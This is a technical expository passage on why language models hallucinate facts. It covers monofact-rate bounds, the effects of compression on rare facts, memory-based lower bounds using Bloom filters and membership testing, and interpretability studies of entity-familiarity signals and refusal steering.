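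Overshadowing can affect facts that are not rare. For example, when the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 who wrote the paper *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures*, it named Kaplan, an author of a more famous paper on scaling laws. A fact may appear in a thousand documents and still be overshadowed by a similar one that appears in a hundred thousand. Zhang and colleagues could measure these ratios precisely only in artificial data, because real text expresses the same fact in too many ways to count.

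### The share of facts seen once

Kalai and Vempala (2024) proved in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* that a model which predicts text well must produce some false statements, even if its training data contains no errors and it has unlimited memory.

Suppose the training data consists of $n$ true statements, drawn independently from a fixed distribution of facts. After training, the model generates statements of the same type without a prompt. The argument then has three steps:

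1. Estimate how much the training data missed. Take out one training statement at random and check whether the same fact appears anywhere in the rest. The chance that it doesn't is the share of statements whose fact appears exactly once. Since the removed statement is a random draw like any other, this share also estimates the chance that the next true statement will be one the training data lacked. Statisticians call this the Good–Turing estimate. Kalai and Vempala call the share the monofact rate, $\widehat{MF}$.
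2. Apply calibration. Sort statements into groups to which the model gives similar probabilities. The model is calibrated if the total probability it gives each group matches how often true text contains statements from that group. If 20% of new true statements are ones the model has never seen, then a calibrated model must put about 20% of its own output on unseen statements. A model that only repeated what it had seen would give those facts 100% of the probability when they deserve 80%.
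3. Count the falsehoods. Nothing in the training data shows which unseen statements are true, and the plausible false ones vastly outnumber the true ones. Nearly all of that 20% therefore goes to false statements.

With probability at least $1-\delta$, the hallucination rate is at least

$$\widehat{MF} - \text{Mis} - \frac{3e^{-s}}{\delta} - \sqrt{\frac{6\ln(6/\delta)}{n}}.$$

Mis is the model's miscalibration, from 0 to 1, and $e^{-s}$ is the ratio of true statements to plausible false ones. The last two terms allow for bad luck in the sample and are usually small.

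Take a training set with a million statements of people's full birth dates, in which 200,000 give a date of birth that appears nowhere else. The monofact rate is 0.20. As in Allen-Zhu and Li's biographies, let there be 67,200 possible dates, so that each true date has 67,199 false alternatives. For a perfectly calibrated model and 99% certainty ($\delta = 0.01$), the bound is

$$0.20 - 0 - 0.0045 - 0.0062 \approx 0.189.$$

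At least 18.9% of the birth dates that the model generates will be false. This bound depends heavily on the number of false alternatives. If the statements gave only the day of the year, with 364 false days for each true one, the third term would be 0.82 and the formula would guarantee nothing at that level of certainty. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) uses the same example but leaves out the small terms. If 20% of birthday facts appear once, a model that has just finished pretraining should be expected to hallucinate on at least 20% of them.

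The 200,000 birth dates that appeared only once matter because their number indicates how many others never appeared at all. In the proof, the model may remember all 200,000 perfectly, so the result does not imply that models forget what they have seen only once. In the coverage-compression model of Wang and colleagues, the error on the unseen dates counts as error from facts that training never covered, and any failures of memory add to it.

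The result depends on several assumptions:

- The facts are atomic ones, such as birth dates.
- The training statements are all true, each document contains at most one fact, and the documents are independent draws from a world that does not change.
- Plausible falsehoods far outnumber facts.
- Given the training data, all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. *Innovation* (2026) puts the idea more simply: outside the training text, a model has no reliable signal that separates facts from hallucinations.
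- The model generates statements freely, without a question to answer.

Birth dates don't quite satisfy the assumption of equal likelihood, because a model that has seen Ann's date of birth can rule out every other date for her. Kalai and Vempala allow for this by multiplying the third term by a factor $r$, the ratio of the most likely unseen statement's probability to the average for unseen statements. If the training data never mentioned a quarter of the people, $r$ would be about 4 and the guaranteed rate would drop from 18.9% to about 17.6%.

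More data does not necessarily help, because in many natural data sets a few items are very common, most are rare, and the share that appears exactly once stays roughly constant as the data grows. However, a model can avoid the bound by being miscalibrated. If it gave unseen statements zero probability, its miscalibration would be about 0.20 and the bound would fall to zero. Kalai and Vempala point out that training after pretraining often reduces hallucination in this way, while making the model less calibrated.

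Miao and Kearns (2025) tested the relationship in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*. They trained simple models, which predict each item from the one before it, on 10,000 statements about films. As the monofact rate rose from 0 to 100%, the hallucination rate rose from about 0 to about 50%. That is only half the monofact rate, but it is compatible with the bound because miscalibration also rose.

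They also made models miscalibrated on purpose by repeating some training examples. Repeating 5% of the examples ten times late in training cut a small T5 model's hallucinations by about 40%, without making it less accurate on direct prompts. But in two GPT-2 models, late repetition increased hallucination, and early repetition reduced it by only 8 to 10%. The method also makes a model more likely to bring up the repeated facts unprompted.

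The bound does not explain invented references. Kalai and Vempala observe that almost every published paper appears more than once online, at least in catalogues and on its authors' pages, so a model has no statistical need to invent any. They suggest limited capacity as one possible cause. The results of Niimi and of Smith and colleagues fit that suggestion, since errors fall as citations increase and as models grow.

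### Whether rare facts are the first to go

If rare facts are the most weakly stored, damaging a model's weights should destroy them first. *The Asymmetric Harms of LLM Compression* (Wu, Semenova and colleagues, 2026) compares facts of different popularity in compressed models, which have been shrunk after training so that they need fewer resources to run. It applies 11 compression methods to three models with 8 or 9 billion parameters, from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. Some methods quantize the weights, and others prune the model by deleting individual weights or whole layers.

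They tested the models on PopQA, split into three equal groups by page views (head, middle and tail), and on a similar benchmark called Head-to-Tail. Before compression, the models were about 30 percentage points more accurate on the head of PopQA than on the rest. Head facts therefore have more accuracy to lose, and comparing losses in percentage points would be misleading. Wu and colleagues instead calculated what share of its original accuracy each group retained:

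$$r_g = \frac{\text{accuracy on group } g \text{ after compression}}{\text{accuracy on group } g \text{ before compression}}.$$

Suppose that accuracy falls from 50% to 40% on head facts and from 10% to 9% on tail facts. The model is still far more accurate on head facts, but it has retained 80% of its original accuracy on them, compared with 90% on tail facts.

The results were close to this. Head facts remained the most accurate group unless compression broke the model completely, but they usually lost a larger share of their original accuracy. The table shows each group's retention on PopQA relative to the model's overall retention, in percentage points, across the three models.

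| Method | Tail | Head |
|---|---|---|
| Rounding to 4 bits (GPTQ, AWQ, OmniQuant) | within 5.3 of overall | within 5.3 of overall |
| Deleting half of the weights individually | 16.5 to 28.4 above | 1.3 to 13.8 below |
| Deleting half of the weights in each small block | 22.7 to 39.5 above | 3.6 to 14.4 below |

A fourth quantization method, AQLM, shifted retention towards the tail much more than the other three. At 3 bits, tail retention was 13.8 to 27.1 points above overall retention. With ShortGPT, which removes whole layers, the gap between tail and head was widest when it removed 10 to 15% of the layers, at 42 to 53 points depending on the model, and narrowed when it removed 25%. Under the harshest settings, such as rounding to 2 bits with GPTQ or AWQ, accuracy fell to nearly zero in every group.

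After compression, models kept a larger share of their accuracy on rare facts (the tail) than on common ones (the head) in 104 of 105 combinations of model and method on PopQA. The same was true in 82 of 105 combinations on Head-to-Tail, where the differences were smaller. This is good evidence that compression does not systematically erase rare facts faster than common ones, at least for models of this size.

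Accuracy on tail questions after compression is limited evidence that rare facts are stored more robustly. A model that can guess a country from a name before compression can probably still guess it afterwards, and guesses may make up a larger part of the score on tail questions. Selection is another possible explanation, since a model knows few tail facts to begin with and those may be the ones it happened to store well. An accuracy score can't separate these explanations.

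Compression also left few signs of which facts were lost. Even mild compression made 22 to 35% of previously correct PopQA answers wrong, while the usual summary scores suggested little damage. Wu and colleagues estimated each model's confidence from the probability it gave its answer, adjusted to match how often such answers were right. Under mild to moderate compression, median confidence in the newly wrong answers was still around 0.4 to 0.6. For Llama, it was often higher for lost head facts than for lost tail facts.

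### A count the model does not have

Frequency predicts recall well enough to serve as a rough guide to which answers to check. *Beyond Math and Code* (2026) describes a training method that looks up how often the names in a model's answer occur together in a large body of text, and rewards higher counts. Statements with higher counts were more often true. But the method also penalised correct statements of rare facts and rewarded false claims about familiar names, and accuracy fell when the researchers removed a separate reward for correct answers.

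These measures, including document counts, page views and citations, all come from outside the model. Training does not record how many times the model sees each fact, so the model cannot look up whether an association came from three documents or three thousand. It may have learned from the training text that Obama is famous, but that does not give it a count of the documents that mentioned him. Any internal sign of how often a name appeared in training would have to be a by-product of learning to predict text.

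## The memory it takes to tell stored facts from plausible inventions

In their bound on factual errors, Wang and colleagues limit the memory a learner can use to store answers. They also let it consult a complete list of the questions that training answered, and they don't count the memory that list would take. With the list, the learner can always tell when to decline. A language model has no such list unless it uses some of the memory in its weights to store one.

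Training can cover $M$ of $N$ questions in $\binom{N}{M}$ different ways, so a list of the covered ones takes $\log_2\binom{N}{M}$ bits. That is about 9,700 bits in the earlier example, where training answered 6,000 of 10,000 questions, or 1.6 bits per covered fact. The learner in that example had 5 bits of memory per covered fact and 1,000 possible answers, and it got at least 40% of the covered facts wrong. If the same memory must also hold the list, 3.4 bits per covered fact remain and the minimum error rises to about 56%.

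The list takes more memory as the number of questions it must rule out grows. If training covered 6,000 of 6 million questions, the list would take about 11.4 bits per covered fact, more than the 10 bits in the answer. People can ask a chatbot about any number of invented people and papers, so the larger figure is closer to its situation.

A learner can also recall answers without any list. Computer scientists use compact structures that return the right value for every key in a set and an arbitrary value for any other key. These structures save space by not storing the keys, so they cannot detect a key from outside the set. A model does something similar when it completes "Brenda Johnston was born in the city of" with "Portland".

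### The Bloom filter

An exact list takes a lot of memory because it never makes a mistake. In 1970 Burton Howard Bloom described a much smaller structure that makes occasional mistakes, now called a Bloom filter. It consists of a row of bits, all initially 0, and several hash functions. A hash function turns a piece of text into a position in the row that looks random but is always the same for the same text. To add an item, a program sets the bits at the item's positions to 1. To check whether an item has been added, it looks at the same bits. If any of them is still 0, the program has not added that item.

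Suppose a filter has a row of ten bits and three hash functions. The functions give "Ann was born on 3 May" positions 2, 5 and 9, and "Bob was born on 7 June" positions 1, 5 and 7. After a program adds both claims, bits 1, 2, 5, 7 and 9 are 1. Someone then checks "Ann was born on 4 May", whose positions happen to be 1, 2 and 9. All three bits are 1, so the filter accepts a claim that nobody added, and nothing in the row distinguishes it from the two true claims.

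A Bloom filter never rejects an item it holds, so all its errors are false positives. A program can always add another item, but as more bits turn to 1, the filter accepts more items that it doesn't hold. About 9.6 bits per item keep the rate of false positives at 1%, however long the items are. Google's Chrome browser used to keep a Bloom filter of malicious web addresses and ran a full check whenever an address matched, but a chatbot working from its weights alone has no full list to check against.

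### The cost per fact

Guo and Li (2026), in *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, treat factual knowledge as a membership testing problem. Their setup has a universe $\mathcal{U}$ of $u$ plausible claims, of which a random subset $\mathcal{K}$ of $n$ claims are facts. Training shows the model every fact and produces weights $W$. For any claim $i$, the model returns a score $\hat{x}_i$ between 0 and 1, its confidence that the claim is a fact. A hallucination is a non-fact with a high score. The memory budget is the mutual information $I(W;\mathcal{K})$, the number of bits the weights carry about which claims are facts.

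In this closed world, a model could avoid every error by remembering exactly what it saw. This removes the cause of error in Kalai and Vempala's bound, namely facts that never appeared in training. Any remaining errors come from limited memory.

Let $\mu_K$ be the distribution of scores that the model gives to facts, and $\mu_N$ the distribution it gives to non-facts. Guo and Li proved that when there are many facts and they make up a tiny share of all claims ($n/u \to 0$), the minimum memory per fact is the smallest possible value of

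$$\mathrm{KL}(\mu_K\,\|\,\mu_N) = \sum_x \mu_K(x)\log_2\frac{\mu_K(x)}{\mu_N(x)}.$$

The sum over the possible scores $x$ is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. It is zero if facts and non-facts have the same distribution of scores, and it grows as the scores typical of facts become rarer among non-facts. The minimum is over all pairs of distributions that keep errors within chosen limits.

A simple case shows where the bits go. Suppose a model has to accept every fact and may wrongly accept a share $q$ of the non-facts. Imagine an endless list of random rules, each of which accepts any given claim with probability $q$. A single rule accepts all $n$ facts with probability $q^n$, so one has to search through roughly $1/q^n$ rules to find one that does. Writing down the number of that rule takes

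$$\log_2\frac{1}{q^n} = n\log_2\frac{1}{q}$$

bits, or $\log_2(1/q)$ per fact. The chosen rule still accepts a share $q$ of everything else, because the search looked only at the facts. Guo and Li use a similar search to build a filter that reaches their bound, although it would be far too slow in practice.

The minimum memory per fact doesn't depend on how long the claims are. If the error rate $q$ is 1%, it is $\log_2 100 = 6.6$ bits. A Bloom filter needs 9.6 bits per fact for the same error rate, about 44% more.

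### The same confidence for facts and inventions

The theorem also gives the best way to distribute scores under a particular penalty for errors. Guo and Li apply it to log loss, the kind of penalty developers use to train language models. The penalty is $-\ln\hat{x}$ for a fact with score $\hat{x}$ and $-\ln(1-\hat{x})$ for a non-fact with that score. Log loss penalizes confident mistakes heavily, so one might expect a model with too little memory to give doubtful claims middling scores.

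The best solution is quite different, and it is unique. Every fact gets the same score $x^*$. Most non-facts get a score of 0, but a share $q$ of them get exactly the same score as the facts. With these distributions, the sum in the KL divergence has only one term. All facts have the score $x^*$, and non-facts have it with probability $q$, so

$$\mathrm{KL}(\mu_K\,\|\,\mu_N) = 1\cdot\log_2\frac{1}{q} = \log_2\frac{1}{q}.$$

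The memory available per fact therefore determines $q$, the share of inventions mistaken for stored facts. With 2 bits per fact, $q$ is $2^{-2}$, or 25%, and with 6.6 bits it is 1%. Each additional bit halves $q$, so reducing it from 1% to 0.1% takes another 3.3 bits per fact.

The shared score depends on how much weight training gives to each kind of error. If facts and non-facts count equally and the budget is 2 bits, the model's total loss is $-\ln x - 0.25\ln(1-x)$. This is lowest at

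$$x^* = \frac{1}{1+0.25} = 0.8.$$

The model is then 80% confident in every fact and in a quarter of all non-facts. For someone who asks about facts and non-facts equally often, this score is calibrated because 80% of the claims that receive it will be true, but it can't show which claims those are.

Even a low $q$ leaves many inventions, because there are so many false claims. In the earlier birth date examples, each person has 67,200 possible dates, so if $q$ is 1%, about 672 false dates per person get the same score as a true one. For the model to have at most a 1% chance of accepting any date at all for an invented person, $q$ has to be about $0.01/67{,}200$, which takes 22.7 bits per fact. Storing a date takes about 16 of those bits, and telling people whose dates the model holds from people whose dates it lacks takes the other 6.6.

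### Why a stricter threshold does not help

With the optimal score, a developer can't remove hallucinations by accepting only claims that score at or above some threshold, because all the facts and a share $q$ of the non-facts score $x^*$. A threshold at or below $x^*$ accepts all of them, and a higher one rejects every fact. Any later step that uses only the score has the same problem.

A model can do better if it uses its memory differently from the start and gives up on some of the facts. Let $\alpha$ be the share of facts that a yes-or-no test accepts and $\beta$ the share of non-facts. Guo and Li show that the minimum number of bits per fact is

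$$\alpha\log_2\frac{\alpha}{\beta} + (1-\alpha)\log_2\frac{1-\alpha}{1-\beta}.$$

Solving this for $\beta$ gives the lowest possible rate of false acceptances:

| Share of facts accepted | Non-facts accepted with 2 bits per fact | Non-facts accepted with 6.6 bits per fact |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 25% | 1% |
| 90% | 15% | 0.42% |
| 80% | 9.7% | 0.17% |
| 50% | 1.6% | 0.0025% |

Giving up half of the facts can thus cut false acceptances from 25% to 1.6% with 2 bits of memory. A model that has the optimal score for log loss can't make this trade afterwards. If it declined at random on half of the claims that score $x^*$, it would still accept 12.5% of the non-facts. A model that will be allowed to decline would therefore benefit from training that accounts for declining.

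A test with limited memory cannot eliminate false acceptances in an unlimited universe unless it rejects every fact, because the first term of the formula grows without limit as $\beta$ approaches zero. A Bloom filter never rejects an item it holds, but no equivalent structure can accept some of its items and nothing else.

Xu and colleagues, whose authors include Guo, derived nearly the same trade-off by another route. Converted to bits, their bound is

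$$\beta \ge 2^{-(R+h_2(\alpha))/\alpha},$$

where $h_2$ is the binary entropy function from the coverage-compression model. $R$ is the number of bits per fact that the model's scores, taken together, reveal about which claims are facts. Since $R$ measures the scores and not the weights, information that never reaches the score does nothing to lower $\beta$. A probe on the hidden states might recover some of that information. However, the limit on $I(W;\mathcal{K})$ applies to probes as well, because a probe that reads the hidden states can't extract more about the facts than the weights hold.

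### Tests on random strings and book numbers

Guo and Li tested how close trained models come to the optimal scores. They drew 15,145 random 15-letter strings as facts and treated all other 15-letter strings as non-facts. They then trained two-layer transformers with 8,767 to 33,085 parameters to tell the two apart. Each training batch contained all the facts and an equal number of newly drawn non-facts.

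Most non-facts scored near zero, but some received high confidence scores that overlapped with those of the facts. This pattern was clearest when the facts' own scores were tightly bunched. The KL divergence between the two sets of scores was about 12% above the smallest possible value for the error rates that the models reached, so ordinary training came close to the limit.

When the researchers gave facts less weight in training, the scores of both facts and non-facts spread out, which the theory does not predict. When they gave facts more weight, the models recognised more of them but hallucinated much more often, and the scores carried less information about each fact. The weighting therefore changed how much memory the models devoted to the task as well as which errors they made. Guo and Li suggest emphasising the rejection of non-facts during training.

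A second experiment used Qwen3.5-2B, a pretrained language model with 2 billion parameters. The researchers froze its weights and trained small LoRA adapters on 10,000 facts. In some runs the facts were random 13-digit IDs, and in others they were real ISBNs, the numbers that identify books. To make the false ISBNs look realistic, the researchers started each one with the first four digits of a real ISBN and gave it a valid check digit.

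Across 12 runs, the divergence was 14 to 22% above the minimum. Real ISBNs fell in the same range as random IDs, so the model's earlier training did not visibly improve its efficiency, although it made learning faster. One ISBN run stored 3.44 bits per fact. Even if the model had used those bits perfectly, about 9% of the false numbers would have received the same score as the real ones.

A made-up ISBN may belong to a real book that was not on the list, so this experiment measured whether the model could recognise its training items, not whether it knew which books exist. That is the right test of membership, but the setting was easier than ordinary pretraining in one respect. The models saw non-facts labelled as false throughout, whereas web text rarely contains a comparable number of plausible falsehoods marked as false.

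### Smaller universes and facts with structure

The theorem assumes that facts are extremely rare among plausible claims, so it is a poor guide to a true-or-false quiz in which half the statements are true. The assumption is a good approximation for birthdays, where one date in 365 is true. At a $q$ of 1%, the correction that Guo and Li derive for denser universes lowers the memory required from 6.6 bits to about 6.4. They also repeated the experiment with small transformers in universes where facts made up 0.3%, 3% and 30% of all claims. The models were 12 to 20% above the minimum in the two sparser universes and 40 to 45% above it in the densest. The overlap between facts and non-facts appeared in all three.

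It also assumes that facts have no pattern. Real facts often do, and a model can reject "Brenda Johnston was born in the city of Tuesday" without storing anything about her. But patterns help only against implausible claims. The false ISBNs shared the visible patterns of the real ones, so knowing those patterns did not bring the model closer to the minimum. The memory requirement applies to whatever remains uncertain after a model has used every pattern it knows.

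Learning patterns takes memory too. Xu and colleagues extend the theory to a world that contains both reusable rules and atomic facts, and they split what a model retains from its training data into three parts:

$$I(W;S) = I(W;\Theta) + I(W;B\mid\Theta) + I(W;K\mid\widetilde{Z}).$$

Here $S$ is the training data, $\Theta$ the rules, $B$ the atomic facts and $\widetilde{Z}$ the full set of true statements that follow from the rules and atomic facts. $K$ now denotes the choice of which true statements appeared in training. The last term is therefore the memory used to record that choice, and recording it does not help the model tell true claims from false ones.

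All three parts share one budget. If a model has to accept every atomic fact, and its budget is $C$ bits for $n_1$ such facts, the share of false atomic claims it accepts is at least

$$2^{-(C-C_{\text{rule}}-C_{\text{gen}})/n_1}.$$

$C_{\text{rule}}$ is the minimum memory needed to recover the rules. $C_{\text{gen}}$ is the minimum memory used for the choice of examples, estimated from how much worse the model does on statements it has not seen. For example, 8 bits per fact would allow a rate as low as 0.4%. If the rules take up a quarter of that memory, 6 bits remain and the lowest possible rate rises to 1.6%.

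Xu and colleagues looked for this competition in small transformers trained on invented relationships. A typical rule is that a father's mother is a grandmother, so two atomic facts about a family imply a derived one. Every model saw the same number of atomic facts and of derived facts, but the derived facts followed from 16, 256 or 6,400 rules. The researchers set the threshold low enough to accept every true fact and counted the false atomic claims that also passed.

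Models of the same size generally accepted more false claims when they had to learn 6,400 rules, while large enough models accepted none. This fits the idea that rules and facts share the same memory, though the experiment did not measure how much each used. The measure is sensitive to outliers, because one badly learned fact lowers the threshold for all the others. Rules can also save memory by letting a model derive facts it would otherwise have to store, so the effect of adding them depends on whether they use more memory than they save.

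### Whether memory is really the constraint

The hardest assumption to check in commercial models is that memory for facts is scarce. At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 8 billion parameters could hold 16 billion bits, enough to test membership for 2.4 billion facts with a $q$ of 1% if the model used its weights for nothing else.

Guo and Li give two reasons why the real memory budget is much smaller. Training methods discourage pure memorization, because a model that depends less on its particular examples tends to do better on new ones. Learning grammar and other widespread patterns also reduces the training loss more than learning rare facts does, so a model learns those patterns first and has only its remaining capacity for rare facts. As evidence, they cite an experiment with 400,000 invented profiles. The largest model, with about 253 million parameters, was correct about 40% of the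 time for people who appeared only four times in training. A model with 7.2 million parameters invented almost everything about them.

The larger model probably failed because four exposures were too few, not because it lacked space. If each profile held about 50 bits, as Allen-Zhu and Li's biographies did, all of them would fit into 20 million bits, far less than the model could hold. The theorem still applies, since it counts only the information that the weights acquired. But it shows only how storing too little information leads to errors, not why the model stored so little.

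The experiments of Zucchet and colleagues suggest another cause. Their model, which became overconfident about unfamiliar people as it began to learn facts, had 44 million parameters, not counting those that represent individual tokens. Its standard training set described 64,000 people, whose biographies hold about 3 million bits by the same rough count. The model therefore probably had plenty of room for a record of which people it had been trained on. However, nothing in its training rewarded such a record, because the loss covered only people in the training data and confident guesses about anyone else did not increase it. In Guo and Li's experiments, by contrast, the training loss penalised every confident mistake about a non-fact. A language model may therefore lack a record of what it has stored because it has no memory to spare or because its training did not reward keeping one.

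Zucchet and colleagues conclude that hallucinations are detectable to some extent, because their model was still less confident about unfamiliar people on average. Under the optimal scores in Guo and Li's theorem, confidence would not help detect the inventions that pass as facts. The two results are compatible because the theorem describes an ideal use of memory under a loss that includes non-facts, and neither condition held for Zucchet and colleagues' model. Zucchet and colleagues suggest that the gap in confidence might shrink as a model of fixed size learns about more people and its internal representations of them move closer together. But the gap barely changed when they increased the population during training.

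The overconfidence also made it harder to teach the model about new people. In the first few hundred steps of further training, the model lost much of what it had stored about the original population and learned very little about the new people. Further training on people who had appeared only rarely in the original data caused no such loss, and accuracy on them rose from about 50% to nearly 70%. The weights therefore responded differently to new names than to names the model had seen before, even when it had stored little about those people.

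### A flag for the whole person

Guo and Li's formula also implies that recognising a person's name takes much less memory than recognising each fact about them, though Guo and Li do not draw this conclusion. The formula counts the memory for each fact separately, but facts about one person share a name, so a model could store a single flag that marks the name as familiar. A flag that wrongly accepts 1% of unfamiliar names takes 6.6 bits per person, or 0.33 bits per fact for a person with 20 stored facts. Testing all 20 facts separately with the same error rate would take 133 bits.

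The flag takes little memory because it doesn't record which of the 20 facts the model kept. It is the same whether the model stored everything about a person or only an employer and a birth year. A yes-or-no record for each fact would take up to 20 more bits per person, about three times the size of the flag. This calculation covers only the memory such records would need, and whether training produces them is an empirical question. But if memory is short, a signal that the name is familiar is easier to fit than a signal that the birthplace is stored. A model with only the familiarity signal could decline to answer questions about Brenda Johnston and still invent a birthplace for someone whose employer it has stored.

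## Signals that a model recognises a name

A record of familiar names would take up far less memory than a record of every stored fact, but that does not show that training produces a record of names. To find out, researchers search a model's hidden states, as it processes names, for a familiarity signal, a quantity that differs between entities the model has learned about and entities it has not. An entity is anything with a proper name, such as a person, a city or a song.

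Familiarity applies to an entity as a whole, not to individual facts about it. A model may recognise Barack Obama and have his birthplace stored, but hold nothing about his first landlord. Attention copies information only from earlier tokens, so in "Barack Obama was born in the city of", the hidden state at "Obama" is the same whatever words come next. A familiarity signal read at that point can reflect how much the model has stored about Obama, but it cannot depend on which fact the rest of the sentence calls for.

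### Estimating knowledge from the name alone

In *Estimating Knowledge in Large Language Models Without Generating a Single Token*, Gottesman and Geva (2024) trained a probe called KEEN to predict how well a model will answer questions about a subject. If the model answers $c$ of $n$ questions correctly, the probe has to predict $y = c/n$. Pythia 12B, for example, answered 8 of 12 questions about George Washington correctly, so its $y$ for Washington is 0.67.

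The researchers gave the model the words "This document describes" followed by the name, without any of the questions, and took the hidden states at the name's last token from three neighbouring layers about three quarters of the way through the model. They rescaled these and averaged them into one vector $z$. The probe's predicted share is $\sigma(\theta \cdot z)$, where $\theta$ is a list of learned weights and $\sigma$ maps the result to a value between 0 and 1.

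Gottesman and Geva used 3,472 subjects from PopQA, with about five questions each, and tested the probe on subjects outside its training set. Across six models, its predictions correlated with actual accuracy at 0.58 to 0.68, while Wikipedia page views correlated at only 0.25 to 0.32. The comparison may understate how well popularity predicts accuracy, because they appear to have used the raw number of views, and accuracy tends to follow the logarithm of frequency. Even so, the hidden state at a name clearly carries information about how well the model can answer questions about that subject.

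A correlation of 0.58 to 0.68 accounts for between a third and a half of the variation in accuracy. Some of the remaining variation is noise in the measured accuracy, since five questions give only a rough estimate of what a model knows about someone. The probe also tends to score little-known subjects too high and well-known ones too low.

A variant of KEEN translates the hidden states into words from the model's vocabulary, as Geva and colleagues did for "Iron Man". It predicts accuracy about as well as the original, and the words give some idea of what the probe picks up. Words such as "Senator" and "Players" raised the predicted score, while the tokens that lowered it were often numbers, abbreviations and word fragments. Gottesman and Geva suggest that the hidden states of little-known subjects hold less content. If so, KEEN measures how much the early layers have added to the name.

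They also tested whether the KEEN score follows changes in the model. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on Wikipedia paragraphs about one subject at a time, for 20 subjects, and scored each new version with the original probe. On average, accuracy on the subject rose by 0.16 and the score by 0.18. Accuracy on other subjects fell, but their scores barely changed. One possible explanation is that the model still encoded those facts but had become worse at recalling them, in which case the score follows what is stored in the weights more closely than the answers the model gives.

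KEEN gives one number per subject. It might predict that a model will be 55% truthful about Napoleon, but as Gottesman and Geva point out, it cannot show that the model doesn't know the name of his military academy.

### Latents for known and unknown entities

Ferrando and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to look for a familiarity signal, then tested whether it affects behaviour. They took 7,487 basketball players, 10,895 films, 7,904 cities and 8,448 songs from Wikidata, a public database of facts. They asked Google's Gemma 2 models, with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters, for three attributes of each player (birthplace, birth date and teams), four of each song and city, and six of each film.

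They labelled an entity "known" if the model got at least two attributes right and "unknown" if it got all of them wrong. They discarded entities with exactly one right answer. They then ran the model on prompts containing the remaining entities and recorded which latents were active at the last token of each name. For latent $j$, let $f_j^{\text{known}}$ be the share of known entities on which it is active and $f_j^{\text{unknown}}$ the share of unknown ones. Its separation score for known entities is

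$$s_j^{\text{known}} = f_j^{\text{known}} - f_j^{\text{unknown}},$$

and its score for unknown entities is the same difference with the sign reversed. A latent that is active on 90% of known entities and 5% of unknown ones would have a separation score of 0.85 for known entities.

A latent could score well on players by responding to something specific to basketball. To rule this out, the researchers ranked latents by their lowest score across the four types and chose those with the highest. They also excluded any latent that was active on more than 2% of tokens in random text. In Gemma 2 2B, the separation scores rose through the early layers, peaked around layer 9 of 26 and then levelled off. The latents that worked for all four types were also in the middle layers. Llama 3.1 8B showed the same pattern.

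The known-entity latent in Gemma 2 2B responds to "LeBron James", to the film *12 Angry Men* and to the Beatles song "Yellow Submarine". The unknown-entity latent responds to the invented player "Wilson Brown" and to the altered titles "20 Angry Men" and "Turquoise Submarine". These titles use ordinary words, so the latent is not just reacting to strange spellings.

As a further check, Ferrando and colleagues took 283 songs released after the models' training data ended. This table shows how often the best latent of each kind was active on their titles:

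| Latent | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown-entity | 53% | 55% | 76% |
| Known-entity | 6% | 22% | 13.4% |

The difference is in the expected direction in all three models, but the detector is far from complete. In Gemma 2 2B, at least 41% of the songs activated neither latent. Some of these titles may have appeared in the training data anyway, since new songs often share a title with an older song or a common phrase.

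The predictability of tokens may also explain a little of the latents' activity, since the second half of an unknown name is harder to predict from the first half than the second half of a famous name. On ordinary web text, the correlation between a latent's activity and the probability of the token was never above 0.07, though tokens that activated the unknown-entity latents tended to be somewhat less predictable than average.

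### Strengthening and removing the signal

Ferrando and colleagues found these latents in base models, which have only been through pretraining. They then tested the latents on the chat versions, which Google had also trained to decline some questions they cannot answer. They asked the chat version of Gemma 2 2B 100 questions about unknown entities of each of the four types. The unaltered model declined some. When they added the unknown-entity direction at the end of the name and at the tokens that close the question, the model declined nearly all the questions of every type. With the direction added, it also declined a question about a well-known basketball player.

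Adding the known-entity direction reduced refusals only slightly overall, but it could make the model invent answers. For example, the unaltered model declined to answer a question about Wilson Brown, but it made up an answer when the direction was added.

Steering shows that a direction can change behaviour, not that the model normally relies on it. For that, the researchers removed the unknown-entity direction $d$ from the model. They edited every matrix $W$ that writes to the hidden state,

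$$W^{\text{new}} = W - W d^{\top} d,$$

with $d$ a row vector of length 1, so that no part of the model could write along that direction any more. Refusals dropped sharply. The model had therefore been using this direction, or something closely aligned with it, when it declined. Because the direction came from the base model, Ferrando and colleagues conclude that chat training probably put an existing signal to a new use.

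The model's answer depends on the strength of the push. When asked where Leo Barnhorst, a player it did not know, was born, the unaltered model named Berlin. A weak push towards "unknown" reduced this to "Germany", and a stronger one made the model reply that it had no access to such information. A push several times stronger still made it change his surname to Barnhart and call him a soccer player. The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, and in Llama the known-entity direction did not reduce refusals.

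Brzezinka (2026), in *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models*, found a clearer effect for known entities in a newer model, Gemma-4-12B. As the model answered questions about Polish athletes, Brzezinka steered it along the difference between its average hidden state for famous athletes and its average for obscure and invented ones. Steering towards "unfamiliar" raised refusals about famous athletes from 24% to 100%. Steering towards "familiar" cut refusals about the obscure and invented athletes from 73% to zero, and the model then wrote fluent biographies of people who did not exist. Random directions of the same size never produced a refusal and often garbled the text. Each group had only 42 athletes, and Brzezinka computed the direction from the same athletes used to test it, so the effect on new names could be smaller.

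### How the signal affects recall

Geva and colleagues looked only at cases of correct recall when they studied the attention heads that fetch attributes from a subject's name. Ferrando and colleagues compared how the same kind of heads behave on known and unknown names.

In Gemma 2 2B, two of these heads fetch attributes for several types of entity. For the basketball player Kawhi Leonard, they promote words such as "Clippers" and "Raptors", two of his teams. Both heads attended much more to known names than to unknown ones. Adding the unknown-entity direction reduced their attention to a known name, and adding the known-entity direction increased their attention to an unknown one. The signal therefore affects both whether the model declines to answer and how much information it draws from a name.

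This suggests two ways a model might invent an answer. If the heads take little from "Brenda Johnston", the words "was born in the city of" will influence the answer more, and the model is likely to name a plausible city. If the known-entity signal is triggered by mistake, the heads will attend strongly to a name for which the model has stored no birthplace. The experiments are consistent with both, but they measured attention, not the source of each invented answer.

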